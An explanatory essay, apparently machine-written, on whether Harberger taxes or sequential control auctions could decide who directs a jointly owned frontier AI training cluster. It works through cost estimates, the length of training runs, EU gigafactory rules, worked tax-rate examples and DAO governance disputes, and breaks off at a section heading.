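# Self-assessed prices and control auctions for shared frontier AI compute

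## What does it mean to control a shared training cluster?

A shared cluster is an AI training facility that several organisations own or fund together. The partners may be governments, companies, research institutes or a mixture. They pool their money because frontier compute, the hardware needed to train the most capable models, costs more than most of them could afford alone. Somebody has to decide what the cluster trains, on which data, in what order and with what precautions. The control right is the right to make those decisions for a limited time, and the controller is the organisation that currently holds it.

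Owners can decide who controls a shared cluster by negotiating, voting or appointing a manager. Two proposals from economics and law would instead keep control open to challenge. Under a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, the holder of an asset declares a price for it, pays a regular fee based on that price and must sell to anyone who offers that price. In a sequential control auction, designed by the legal scholar Jeff Strnad, anyone may trigger an auction for temporary control, and the winner posts deposits to back its promises. Both proposals were designed for other assets. Whether either would suit a training cluster depends a good deal on what a cluster is and what there is in it to control.

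### The machine and its price

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialised for AI. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Sites use different chip models, so analysts compare them in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia GPU. The largest known site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which is owned by SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It had about 1.5 million H100 equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

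In August, when the site was smaller, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capital cost at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts and projected $58.0 billion for the finished facility in early 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Applying either cost per gigawatt to the site's November size gives between $47 billion and $55 billion. These numbers are rough, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about one power estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also go out of date quickly. In March 2025 the leading machine had about $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

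The yearly cost of a cluster matters as much as the purchase price for questions of control. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt American site estimates this cost at $8.5 billion with capital costs spread over the life of the equipment, or about $13 billion if the chips last only three years. That is $23 million to $36 million a day. Switching the cluster off would save little, since the model's inputs imply an electricity bill of only about $0.6 billion a year. If a site of this size sat idle for a month while one controller moved out and the next moved in, more than $600 million would be wasted.

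### How long a run lasts, and why it is hard to hand over

A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, step by step to fit the training data. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to reach a ceiling of roughly nine months around 2027 (with a range of 2025 to 2029).

The ceiling on the length of a training run comes from opportunity cost. Suppose a developer wants a finished model on a fixed date and starts *T* years before it. A longer run does more computing, in proportion to *T*, but commits the developer to the chips and methods available at the start. If these improve at a continuous rate *g*, starting *T* years early multiplies the effective computing by e^(−*gT*). The product *T*·e^(−*gT*) is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that better algorithms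 cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times more per dollar each year. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, so *g* is about 1.4 and *T* is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches the institute's own median figure. A six-month control right would be too short to cover such a run.

A new controller could technically take over a half-finished training run. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the training program's internal state, and another team could resume from the latest one. But that team would need the training code, the data, the order in which the data were due to appear, and the outgoing staff's knowledge of what had gone wrong and how they had patched it. It would also inherit choices about data and safety that it did not make and might not be able to inspect. Starting over would waste what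 the partners had already spent, which is more than $4 billion for a one-gigawatt site that has worked on a single run for six months. If the partners pause to negotiate, then at the rates above, each month of delay gives a rival who starts from scratch another 12 percent of effective computing for the same money.

This argument is based on how training works, and experience might weaken it. For instance, Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, so a run can tolerate some changes. But a change of controller would interrupt more than the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that before the run that produces a named model, companies use large amounts of computing on small experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. Whoever controls a cluster directs all of this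 work, and much of what the staff have learned from it stays in their heads.

### Hours, direction and models

Disputes over "access to compute" tend to conflate three goods. The first is computing hours, the use of a stated number of chips for a stated time. The second is direction, the authority to decide what the cluster as a whole does, including who gets the hours, when to expand and when to stop a run. The third is the trained models, whose weights can be copied and used elsewhere long after the controller has left. An agreement may give each good to a different party.

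The two Colossus sites show that one company can own chips that another uses. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI owns the chips at the older and smaller site, which cost about $12.9 billion, and in May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to use all of its capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. In a passage of its securities filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, SpaceX says that the agreements cover capacity at both sites and that it was meanwhile training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

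Musk later described the Colossus 1 arrangement as a 180-day lease, followed by a 90-day right of cancellation on both sides. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that if compute became very tight "we might need it back at some point". The two accounts differ on how long Anthropic could count on staying, but in both, SpaceX can take the machine back within months. A customer that buys every hour at a site comes close to directing it while the contract runs, but the owner still decides who uses it next. A shared cluster has no single owner to make that decision, so a Harberger tax or a control auction would have to determine who gets control.

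Markets in compute hours are developing quickly, but they don't close the gap. In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a plan for what they called the first tradable financial market for GPU compute. Auctionomics is a market-design firm that the Nobel laureate Paul Milgrom co-founded, and OneChronos runs an electronic venue for trading shares. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes a long struggle to define the product, because buyers think in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, while sellers think in clusters of chips over periods of time. The partners settled on a standard unit, but Milgrom would not disclose its details. A start-up could use such a unit to resell spare capacity from day to day or fix a price for next year.

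The cloud company Fluence also offers auctions for reserved GPU clusters with set dates and terms, according to its release in Fortune (2026). Kutler (2026) reported in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* that the exchange operator CME Group had scheduled two futures contracts on compute for 5 October 2026, so that firms could hedge against price changes.

All of this works because hours are divisible and, with some standardisation, interchangeable, so a bidder who loses today can buy tomorrow or from someone else. Control of a particular cluster is indivisible, and only one party holds it at a time. Buying hours also doesn't give a customer any say over what the other customers train, which is likely to be what a government that has invested in the facility cares about.

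### How shared facilities settle the matter today

The European Union's AI gigafactories are the most developed case. They are large, mostly privately financed facilities from which public bodies will buy guaranteed computing time. Their legal basis is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The call for bids opened at the end of July and covers seven sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Each site must offer at least 75,000 H100 equivalents, and the larger ones at least 100,000. The 75,000 minimum is about three times the call's figure for JUPITER (about 24,000), the German machine it uses as a benchmark, but only a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity.

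The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides control among several parties. Independent experts help to evaluate the bids, and the Governing Board of the Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for supercomputing, then makes the award from a ranked list. Every bidder must name a Coordinator under European control. The Coordinator must be the consortium's strategic and operational lead, not just an administrative go-between, so it comes nearest to a controller in the sense used here. It is designated within the consortium, an arrangement that must last at least five years. Competition for direction therefore takes place mainly at the start, when consortia bid against each other. The call also states that industrial and public users must be certain of keeping exclusive control over their own models.

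The public side buys hours of computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's commitment to buy access time may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and that participating states must at least match it. It also points to a clause that lets large global customers keep operational autonomy over the capacity they take. A few such customers could end up deciding what much of a gigafactory does without any formal right to direct it. Member states vote on the Governing Board, and the Council's preparatory note, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), records that negotiators adjusted those voting rights to the board's new tasks. But under the call, the board decides which consortia win and how much time the public buyers get, not what the cluster trains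 from day to day.

National research clusters fit into the same framework more simply. A member state that runs a public AI or supercomputing facility can offer the Joint Undertaking an agreed amount of access time if the facility has earned an EU quality seal. This again transfers access time, and the Regulation describes no accompanying transfer of authority over the machine.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The 29 researchers and policy specialists, many of them at European institutions, argue that middle-sized economies should pool computing power, talent and data to build frontier models of their own. Members would make calibrated contributions of money, hardware, data or staff and receive access and licences in proportion, following the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. The founding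 members would choose whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. The blueprint is much less specific about how the project would be directed. It calls for oversight by member states together with "operational autonomy for appointed leadership", and warns against slow consensus procedures, but sets no rule for choosing or replacing that leadership.

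The blueprint projected that the leading cluster's hardware would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and the leading training run $1.1 billion, though it cautioned that the methods behind such figures are shaky. If hardware made up the usual share of the $35.8 billion at Colossus 2, it came to about $24 billion by August, more than four times the projection. A partnership that wanted to stay at the frontier would therefore be sharing a much larger asset than its designers planned for, and a vague clause about leadership would matter more.

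None of these accounts describes a Harberger tax or a control auction in use. Colossus has an owner with customers, the gigafactories will have Coordinators whose consortia won a tender, and the blueprint leaves the question of control to its founders. Claims about how either mechanism would perform on a training cluster are therefore inferences from theory and from other assets.

### A $50 billion example

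To make the deductions concrete, suppose several governments, two companies and a research institute jointly own a cluster worth $50 billion. At Epoch AI's typical rates, it would have a little over 1.1 gigawatts of computing equipment and cost almost $10 billion a year. The partners keep their ownership shares throughout, and only the control right can change hands. That right is worth much less than the cluster because it is temporary. One organisation, the incumbent, holds it now. Several challengers want it, including a commercial laboratory that would train a product and a public institute that would train models for science. Each knows roughly what a year of control would be worth to itself after costs, but can only guess what it would be worth to the others.

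Suppose the incumbent values control for the coming year at $6 billion. Under ordinary property rules, it may name any price or refuse to sell. It believes the next challenger's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $12 billion. Asking $6 billion would bring it no profit. Asking $9 billion maximises its expected gain, giving it a one-in-four chance of making $3 billion. But there is also a one-in-four chance that the challenger values control at between $6 billion and $9 billion. That challenger would gain more from control than the incumbent would lose, but won't pay $9 billion, so half of the worthwhile transfers fail.

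This is the holdout problem, the starting point of *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (2016) by Posner and Weyl, the legal scholar and the economist who revived Harberger's scheme. They treat every owner as a small monopolist, whose power to wait for a better price keeps assets from the people who could use them best. They call this a loss of allocative efficiency, which requires that whoever gains most from an asset holds it. They even call allocative efficiency impossible under private ownership, relying on a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about bargaining between parties who do not know each other's valuations. Many lawyers and economists, following Ronald Coase, would reply that a handful of well-informed parties can usually strike a deal. A cluster has few potential controllers, which makes a deal easier, but they guard their research plans closely, so they may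 know too little about each other's valuations to reach one.

Taking control from the incumbent at regular intervals and auctioning it would prevent holdout but discourage investment. The economist William Vickrey showed how an auction could place an asset with the user who values it most, and an incumbent that must give up control anyway can't hold out for a higher price. But suppose the incumbent could spend $300 million on a better internal network that would make next year's control worth $500 million more to any holder. If it has an even chance of losing control without being paid for the network, it expects only $250 million back and doesn't upgrade. This violates investment efficiency, the condition that the holder makes every improvement worth more than it costs. Secure ownership would satisfy the condition, because an owner could recover the money by charging more when it sold.

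The severity of the conflict depends on the kind of improvement. Posner and Weyl recount an argument by Milgrom, who now designs GPU auctions, and William Rogerson that if an investment makes an asset more valuable only to the investor, a competitive auction gives the right incentive, because the investor benefits exactly when it keeps the asset. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch objected that most investments also benefit later holders, and showed that auctions perform very badly, worse than simple ownership, when the benefit goes entirely to the buyer. A training cluster involves both kinds of investment, since software that the incumbent tunes to its own models is of little use to anyone else, while cooling, networking and a well-trained operations crew also benefit the next controller. A controller with an insecure position would be tempted to neglect the cooling, networking and crew.

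In a reply to Posner and Weyl, the property scholar Lee Anne Fennell judges their scheme unworkable as it stands, because the value of one property depends so much on what happens to those around it. But she accepts that the tension is real, and credits them with exposing how ownership can "both encourage and impede efficient activity". Her objection also has some force for compute, because a cluster is worth most to a controller that already has the right data and research staff, and a forced sale of the control right transfers neither.

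Both kinds of efficiency count only what the control right is worth to the people who might hold it. They leave out external harm, which is loss borne by people who neither buy nor sell control, as when a factory's smoke drifts over its neighbours. Frontier models may expose everyone to such harm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that the dangerous capabilities of powerful, general-purpose systems create externalities on a global scale. If the commercial laboratory in the example trains a model that helps intruders break into hospital networks, the hospitals bear a loss that was not reflected in the price the laboratory was willing to offer. A partner government might well prefer the public institute at a lower bid, but neither the incumbent's asking price nor a plain auction for the control right lets it express that preference.

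## How does taxing a self-declared price make a holder state it honestly?

Under a Harberger tax, declaring a higher price raises the holder's fee, but declaring a lower one makes it more likely that they will have to sell the asset for less than it is worth to them. At one particular fee rate, these incentives balance and the holder does best by declaring exactly what the asset is worth to them. That rate differs between holders and discourages investment, so the tax's present-day advocates recommend a lower one.

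### From raising revenue to moving assets

Harberger wanted to raise revenue. In a paper written for a 1962 conference in Santiago and published in 1965, he looked for a way to tax property in Latin America that left no room for corruption. He proposed letting owners value their own property under the threat of a forced sale. Lawyers disliked the idea, but Harberger answered that owners who had stated the price they would accept should be willing to sell for 20 percent more.

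Taxing a declared price changes what owners declare, and for decades scholars treated this as a defect. Nicolaus Tideman showed in a 1969 dissertation that such a tax makes a sale more likely, but he did not model whether the extra sales leave people better off. Saul Levmore, a legal scholar who developed self-assessment further in 1982, thought the effect on turnover "perhaps unfortunate". Weyl and Zhang recount this history in *Ownership of the Means of Production* (2016) and argue that the effect is useful. If owners normally ask too much, a tax that lowers their prices can move assets to people who value them more. Posner and Weyl worked out the legal side, using an earlier draft of the same mathematics.

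Weyl and Zhang mainly had public resources in mind, such as oilfields, fisheries and radio spectrum. They also suggest that a corporation could use the tax to manage equipment that its people share, which is the closest of their applications to a shared cluster.

### The price a holder declares

Weyl and Zhang's basic model has one holder and one challenger. The holder values the asset at *v*. It doesn't know the challenger's value, but it knows the distribution *F*, where *F*(*p*) is the probability that the challenger values the asset at less than *p*. The holder declares a price *p* and pays a fee of *τp* whatever happens next. The challenger buys if its own value is above *p*. The holder therefore expects to end up with

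(1 − *F*(*p*))·*p* + *F*(*p*)·*v* − *τp*.

Write *q* for the probability of a sale, 1 − *F*(*p*). The same expression then becomes

(1 − *τ*)·*v* + (*q* − *τ*)·(*p* − *v*).

Only the second term depends on the price. It equals the profit of a trader who sells a fraction *q* of the asset to challengers and buys back a fraction *τ* from the tax collector, both at price *p*.

Suppose the fee rate equals the probability of a sale at the holder's true value, so that *τ* = 1 − *F*(*v*). Declaring *v* makes the second term zero. If the holder declares more, a sale becomes less likely than *τ*, so it buys back more than it sells, at a price above its value, and loses money. If it declares less, it sells more than it buys back, at a price below its value, and also loses money, so its best choice is to declare *v*. When the rate is lower than this, the holder is a net seller and overstates its value,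 and when the rate is higher, it is a net buyer and understates it. Weyl and Zhang call this the net trade property.

An earlier version of this reasoning, which suits a jointly owned machine, concerns how to dissolve a partnership. Posner and Weyl describe a 1987 scheme by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer in which each partner bids for the company, and the higher bidder buys the other out at the average of the two bids. If a partner owns 60 percent and has a 60 percent chance of winning, a higher bid raises both what the partner pays for the other 40 percent after winning and what the partner receives for its own 60 percent after losing. These effects cancel, so the partner has no reason to misstate its value. In a Harberger tax, the public takes the place of the other partner, with a share equal to the fee rate.

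The $50 billion cluster can supply the numbers. The incumbent values a year of control at $6 billion, as before. To keep the figures round, let the challenger's value lie anywhere between zero and $10 billion with equal probability, instead of the earlier $12 billion. The chance of a sale at price *p* is then 1 − *p*/10, and setting the derivative of the incumbent's expected gain to zero gives, in billions of dollars,

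*p* = 5(1 − *τ*) + *v*/2.

| Fee rate | Declared price | Chance of a sale | Fee paid | Expected loss from control in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 billion | 20% | none | $200 million |
| 20% | $7 billion | 30% | $1.4 billion | $50 million |
| 40% | $6 billion | 40% | $2.4 billion | none |
| 60% | $5 billion | 50% | $3.0 billion | $50 million |

Without a fee, the incumbent turns away every challenger who values control at between $6 billion and $8 billion. There is a one-in-five chance of meeting such a challenger, who on average values control at $1 billion more than the incumbent does, so the expected loss is $200 million. A 20 percent fee halves the markup but removes three quarters of the loss, because it halves the chance of a blocked sale and the sales that remain blocked are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains. At 60 percent, the incumbent declares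 less than its true value and sometimes loses control to a challenger who values it less than the incumbent does.

The tax rate that makes a holder declare its true value depends on what that value is. At 40 percent, an incumbent that valued control at $8 billion would declare $7 billion, while one that valued it at $3 billion would declare $4.5 billion. Weyl and Zhang acknowledge that no single rate can make everyone honest. In their simulations of repeated trading, owners with the highest values sometimes lose the asset to buyers with lower ones. If the rate were badly chosen, the controllers with the most use for a cluster could lose it in the same way.

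Honesty also depends on what the holder believes about its challengers. If the incumbent thought the challengers' values ran up to $12 billion, it would ask for $6.6 billion at a 40 percent fee, and only a 50 percent fee would bring its price down to $6 billion. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, bidders who start on equal terms each do best to bid their true value, whatever they think of the others.

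Shared ownership adds a complication that isn't in the model. The fee would presumably go to the partners, and the incumbent may be one of them. If it owns a quarter of the cluster and gets a quarter of the revenue back, a 40 percent fee costs it only 30 percent, so it declares $6.5 billion. To offset this, the partners would have to raise the rate to about 53 percent or exclude the incumbent when they distribute the revenue.

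### What the fee does to investment

The fee falls on improvements as well. Suppose the holder can spend *c*(*η*) on something that makes the asset worth *η* more to everyone. It can raise its declared price by *η* without losing any buyers, because their values have risen by the same amount. So it collects *η* whether it keeps the asset or sells it, and pays *τη* more in fees. It goes on investing until

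*c*′(*η*) = 1 − *τ*,

that is, until another dollar of improvement costs 1 − *τ* dollars. The efficient rule is to continue until it costs a full dollar.

The $300 million network upgrade would make control worth $500 million more to any holder. The incumbent would keep $400 million of that benefit under a 20 percent fee and build the upgrade, but under a 60 percent fee it would keep only $200 million and wouldn't build it. At 40 percent, the rate at which it states its price honestly, it would break even, and it wouldn't build any worthwhile project that costs slightly more relative to its benefit. Weyl and Zhang find no such distortion in improvements that help only the holder, such as software tuned to its own models.

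The fee takes the largest share of the benefit from slow projects, because the holder of a long-lasting licence pays it again every year. The holder keeps only a fraction (1 − *τ*)^(*t*+1) of a benefit that arrives *t* years later. At a fee of 20 percent a year, it keeps 80 percent of an immediate benefit but 41 percent of one that arrives after three years, as the benefit of a new power connection or cooling plant would. At 2.5 percent a year, it would still keep 90 percent of the three-year benefit.

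The best rate therefore lies between zero and the honest rate. Suppose the ideal programme of improvements to the cluster would cost $1.25 billion and add $2.5 billion of value, with costs rising as the square of the value added. With no fee, the partners lose $200 million to blocked sales and nothing to missing improvements. At 40 percent, they lose nothing to blocked sales but $200 million to missing improvements. At 20 percent, they lose $50 million to each, and the total of $100 million is the smallest loss possible at any rate. The first few percentage points of the fee allow the most valuable transfers and deter only improvements that were barely worth making, while the last few add only transfers with little to gain and deter more valuable improvements. Posner and Weyl give a similar illustration for an asset that ought to change hands 30 percent of the time. A 10 percent fee achieves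 roughly five ninths of the gain from better allocation that a 30 percent fee would, with one ninth of the investment loss.

A higher rate would be tolerable if the tax collector could see improvements and pay for them. Posner and Weyl propose deducting verified investment from the fee, and hope that sensors and image analysis will eventually make this practical for houses. Investment in a cluster's hardware is easier to verify, because chips, switches and cooling units come with invoices and the partners can count them. The partners would find it much harder to measure how well the incumbent had trained the operations crew.

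### Where to set the rate

Recommended tax rates have varied. In August 2016, Posner and Weyl quoted annual rates of 5 to 10 percent for a wide range of assets, about 7 percent if all property had to share one rate, and near 1 percent for easily traded assets whose value depends heavily on investment. By December, Weyl and Zhang had settled on 2.5 percent. They fitted a model of repeated trading to an asset that changes owners at a rate of 5 percent a year, roughly the rate for manufacturing plants. Their rule of thumb was to charge half the observed turnover rate, which raised the value the asset produced by about 4 percent. The best rate in their simulations ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percent, depending mostly on how much of the asset's value came from investment.

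*Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) renamed the proposal "depreciating licences" and recommended a higher rate, roughly 10 to 20 percent a year, for a band of American radio spectrum. A licence with a 10 percent rate never expires, but a tenth of it reverts to the regulator each year, and the holder must buy that tenth back at a price it names. Naming a price *x* for the tenth commits the holder to sell the whole licence for 10*x*, so it pays 10 percent of its declared price each year, as it would under a 10 percent Harberger tax.

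Milgrom and his co-authors also described the foothold auction, a version that would fit more easily into existing practice. The regulator would auction each licence every three years. At 10 percent annual depreciation, an incumbent would pay 30 percent of the final price if it won and receive 70 percent as compensation if it lost.

In the manuscript *Depreciating Licenses* (2016, last revised January 2018), Weyl and Zhang kept the self-assessed price and advised regulators to choose the rate by targeting the observed frequency of turnover. The published article (Weyl and Zhang 2022) has the same title but a different mechanism. In the June 2021 text (Weyl and Zhang 2021), they replaced the declared price with a recurring second-price auction that resembles the foothold design. The incumbent starts with a share 1 − *τ* of the licence. If it wins, it pays a fraction *τ* of the runner-up's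 bid. If it loses, the winner pays the second-highest bid and the incumbent gets 1 − *τ* of the money.

Under this design, the incumbent's own bid no longer sets its fee, so it has less reason to bid low. In the cluster example, it would bid $7.8 billion at a 20 percent rate and $7.5 billion at 40 percent, where the self-assessed price would be $6 billion. Its bid falls to its true value only at 100 percent, when it has no stake left and no reason to make improvements that others could use. But no rate pushes the bid below the true value, so a regulator that guesses wrong can't cause the bad sales in the last row of the table. The effect on investment is the same under both designs.

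The 2021 text recommends no rate. In its only numerical example, the best rate is about 34 percent and the gain about 2 percent, and Weyl and Zhang call these numbers illustrative. The later model uses a different payment rule, and every holder draws a fresh value each period, so the asset should change hands far more often than a factory does. The rate in the example is fourteen times the earlier one, but because of these differences it doesn't show that Weyl and Zhang came to favor a heavier tax.

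None of these figures transfers directly to a cluster. The half-of-turnover rule needs an existing market in similar assets, and there is no record of control over shared clusters being traded in one. The partners would have to guess, and should guess lower if a handover is costly. A handover that left the $50 billion cluster idle for a month would cost about $0.8 billion, at almost $10 billion a year. If the challenger bore that cost, control should move only when the challenger valued it at $6.8 billion or more, and the honest rate would fall from 40 to 32 percent. In Weyl and Zhang's later simulations, higher transaction costs also lower the best rate.

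In their 2016 simulations, the tax performed best when an owner's value declined gradually. When values could suddenly drop to zero, as when a family decides to move house, the greatest attainable gain fell from 4.1 to 2.7 percent. Control of a cluster probably resembles the family house, since it is worth a great deal in the middle of a training run and much less once the run is over, and a constant tax rate would suit neither period.

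### What happened when people tried it

Denmark used a form of self-assessment for its Sound Dues, the tolls on ships passing between the North Sea and the Baltic. Merchants declared the value of their cargo and paid 1 or 2 percent of it, and the Crown could buy the cargo at the declared value. A merchant who overstated the value paid too much toll, and one who understated it risked having to sell the cargo for too little. Rival merchants could not buy cargo this way, so the rule raised revenue but did not move cargo to better users.

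The largest recent experiment Weyl and Zhang know of was in Taiwan. It followed a plan by Sun Yat-sen, the founder of modern China, to have landowners declare the value of their own land for taxation. Again, only the government could force a sale. Weyl and Zhang give no figures for how accurate the declarations were, but their theorem suggests that owners would understate values if the tax rate exceeded the chance of a forced sale. If the tax were 1 percent a year and officials bought only one plot in a thousand each year, an owner would in effect buy back far more than it sold, and so would gain by declaring a low price. The threat of a forced sale deters understatement only if someone is likely to buy, and private challengers who stand to gain are more reliable buyers than a tax office.

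Horse racing uses a similar private scheme, called a claiming race. An owner enters a horse at a stated price, and anyone eligible may buy it for that sum. No fee depends on the price, but a higher price puts the horse against stronger opponents, which also discourages owners from overstating it. The first digital trials were small. In 2019 the artist Simon de la Rouviere put a digital artwork on permanent sale on the Ethereum blockchain, with the owner paying a continuing fee based on the price they declared. The trial showed that software can enforce the rules, but one artwork with a few interested buyers provides little evidence about whether the declared prices were honest.

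Laboratory experiments are better suited to that question, because the experimenter assigns the values and can see who misstates them. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) tested two such taxes on a standard holdout problem, in which a developer needs several plots and each owner can spoil the project. Sellers publicly declared prices for their land. Overstating the price raised a seller's tax, and understating it let the developer buy the land cheaply. Both taxes increased the share of projects that succeeded and the gains from trade, compared with a control group in which declarations didn't affect tax, but the improvements were either statistically insignificant or temporary.

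Developers in the taxed groups did succeed much more often than buyers in earlier experiments, who had faced costly delays or shortages of capital. But sellers in the control group also declared prices, so declaring them publicly may have caused part of the effect that the theory attributes to the tax. The experiment is only a loose guide to a cluster, where one incumbent faces several challengers and nobody needs to assemble anything. It is still the most direct evidence here on the incentive itself, but the support it offers is weak.

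### Objections to the forced sale

Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who defends strong property rights, is among the critics who argue that self-assessed taxes distort both the values people declare and the markets around them. Weyl and Zhang agree that the taxes have these effects but dispute that this makes them harmful. They argue that owners already overstate what they would accept, so a tax that lowers their declared prices corrects an existing distortion as long as the tax rate stays below the turnover rate. That is a good answer for the first three rows of the table, but Epstein is right about the fourth. The dispute therefore depends on whether the partners can tell which row they are in.

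Fennell objected that the value of one property depends on what happens to those around it. Posner and Weyl would let owners list things that belong together as a bundle with one price. This would work for a cluster's chips, cooling and power contracts, but not for the researchers or the training code, because Posner and Weyl's scheme explicitly excludes labour and intellectual property.

The tax can also be hard on owners who are attached to what they own. An elderly owner may love a family house but have too little cash to pay the tax on what it is worth to her. Posner and Weyl doubt that such attachments are common and expect them to weaken if people own fewer things outright, though that prediction is speculative. They add that the tax would lower asset prices to between a quarter and a half of their present level, making the payments easier to bear, and that owners could insure against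 the rest.

A government that joined for strategic reasons might regard control of a training cluster as something that money can't replace. It could still keep control by declaring a higher price and paying more tax. In the example, an incumbent facing a 20 percent fee could rule out a sale, and so any challenge to its control, by declaring $10 billion. Its fee would rise from $1.4 billion to $2 billion, and the partners would get the extra $600 million.

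Posner and Weyl also consider wealthy buyers who force a sale out of spite. They reply that keepsakes rarely change hands, so the tax on them would be low and owners could protect them cheaply by declaring a high price. This reply is weaker against a rival laboratory that wants the cluster to stand idle, because the rival would have a commercial reason to pay and the tax on a cluster would not be low.

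Forced sales can also wreck a holder's plans. Posner and Weyl's simplest remedy is a grace period of a few months before the old holder must leave. They also suggest letting a holder declare, in advance, a period of up to a year or two during which nobody can remove it. Buyers get a last chance to claim the asset before the period begins. During the period, the holder may raise its price but not lower it, and a buyer may lock in the current price and take possession at the end. The holder may not accept money for leaving early, because that would let it hold out for more money again.

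A protected period of nine months would cover the longest training runs that Epoch AI expects, but it would also make challengers wait. A buyer that locked in its price after one month would receive the machine eight months later, when new chips would deliver about 22 percent more computing per dollar at Epoch AI's rate of improvement. Challengers would offer less to account for this, so protecting training runs would bring back some of the stagnation that the tax was meant to fix.

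Anyone selling electricity to a cluster or renting hours on it might hesitate to sign a long contract if the cluster could change hands at any moment. *Self-Funding Harberger Taxes*, an essay on copyright, raises the same concern when it asks who would sign a decades-long deal worth billions with the Tolkien estate if its ownership were that uncertain. Posner and Weyl's treatment of leases and mortgages would help, since a buyer would take on the asset's existing obligations. The essay also notes that people who each suffer a little from an owner's behaviour can't easily combine to buy the owner out, and the same would be true of outsiders exposed to harm from a cluster.

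A challenger will want to inspect what it is buying, but its interest could prompt the incumbent to raise the price. Posner and Weyl would let a prospective buyer pay a non-refundable fee, perhaps 1 percent of the declared price, to freeze that price during an inspection. On a $6 billion declaration, the fee would be $60 million. This would deter idle curiosity but might not deter a competitor that hoped to learn how the incumbent trains its models, so the partners would have to restrict what an inspector could see.

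A holder that doesn't want to sell could also declare a low price to save on the fee, then make the asset unattractive to everyone else. Weyl and Zhang reply that this is unprofitable when the fee rate is below the chance of a sale, because the holder then gains more from eager buyers than it loses in fees. In the example, this holds at a 20 percent fee, where the incumbent loses about ten cents for every dollar by which it reduces the cluster's value to challengers but not to itself. But at a 60 percent fee, it gains ten cents per dollar, and it could easily reduce that value by leaving its operating software undocumented.

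## How does an auction for temporary control pick a winner and hold it to its promises?

Under a Harberger tax, a holder must sell to anyone who will pay the price it has declared. Strnad (2024) notes in *Economic DAO Governance* that if several challengers would pay, choosing among them calls for an auction much like his own, which finds the party that can add most to the asset's value. The winner promises to raise the market value by a stated amount and forfeits some of its deposits if the value falls short.

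Strnad designed the auction for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which operate largely through code on a blockchain and have no central management. Token holders vote on decisions, usually with one vote per token, and the tokens trade publicly, much like shares. Many DAOs run financial services, and *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAOs together hold more than $30 billion.

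### Votes without ownership

Strnad wanted to replace voting as the way to decide who controls a DAO, because a few large token holders tend to dominate the votes. On the four platforms that *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined, the top three or four holders could have decided almost every vote by themselves. Small holders have little reason to resist, because studying a proposal takes time, one small vote rarely changes the result, and most of the benefit of a better decision goes to other people.

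Someone can also borrow tokens, vote with them and return them, while the lender bears any change in their price. Legal scholars call this empty voting. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction, used it to gain a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency, and immediately passed a malicious proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

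Strnad's example of empty voting is the struggle over Steem, the blockchain behind the social media site Steemit. In February 2020 Steemit's chairman announced he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sun also acquired the 20 percent of Steem tokens that the founders had set aside. Users feared he would move the site to Tron, so on 24 February they changed the software to disable those tokens' voting power.

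A week later Sun's side reversed the change with the help of three cryptocurrency exchanges. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that Huobi, Binance and Poloniex used tokens held on their platforms to contribute more than 42 million units of voting power. Steemit and Tron then installed 20 of their own "witnesses", the elected operators who run the network. Huobi and Binance soon withdrew their votes and denied taking bribes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

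Under Strnad's rules, Sun would have had to win control by promising a higher price for Steem tokens and backing the promise with his own money, rather than by using the exchanges' votes. To keep him out, the users would have had to make a better offer and have the money to back it, rather than switch off his votes, even if their objection to him had nothing to do with the token price.

### What a bidder offers

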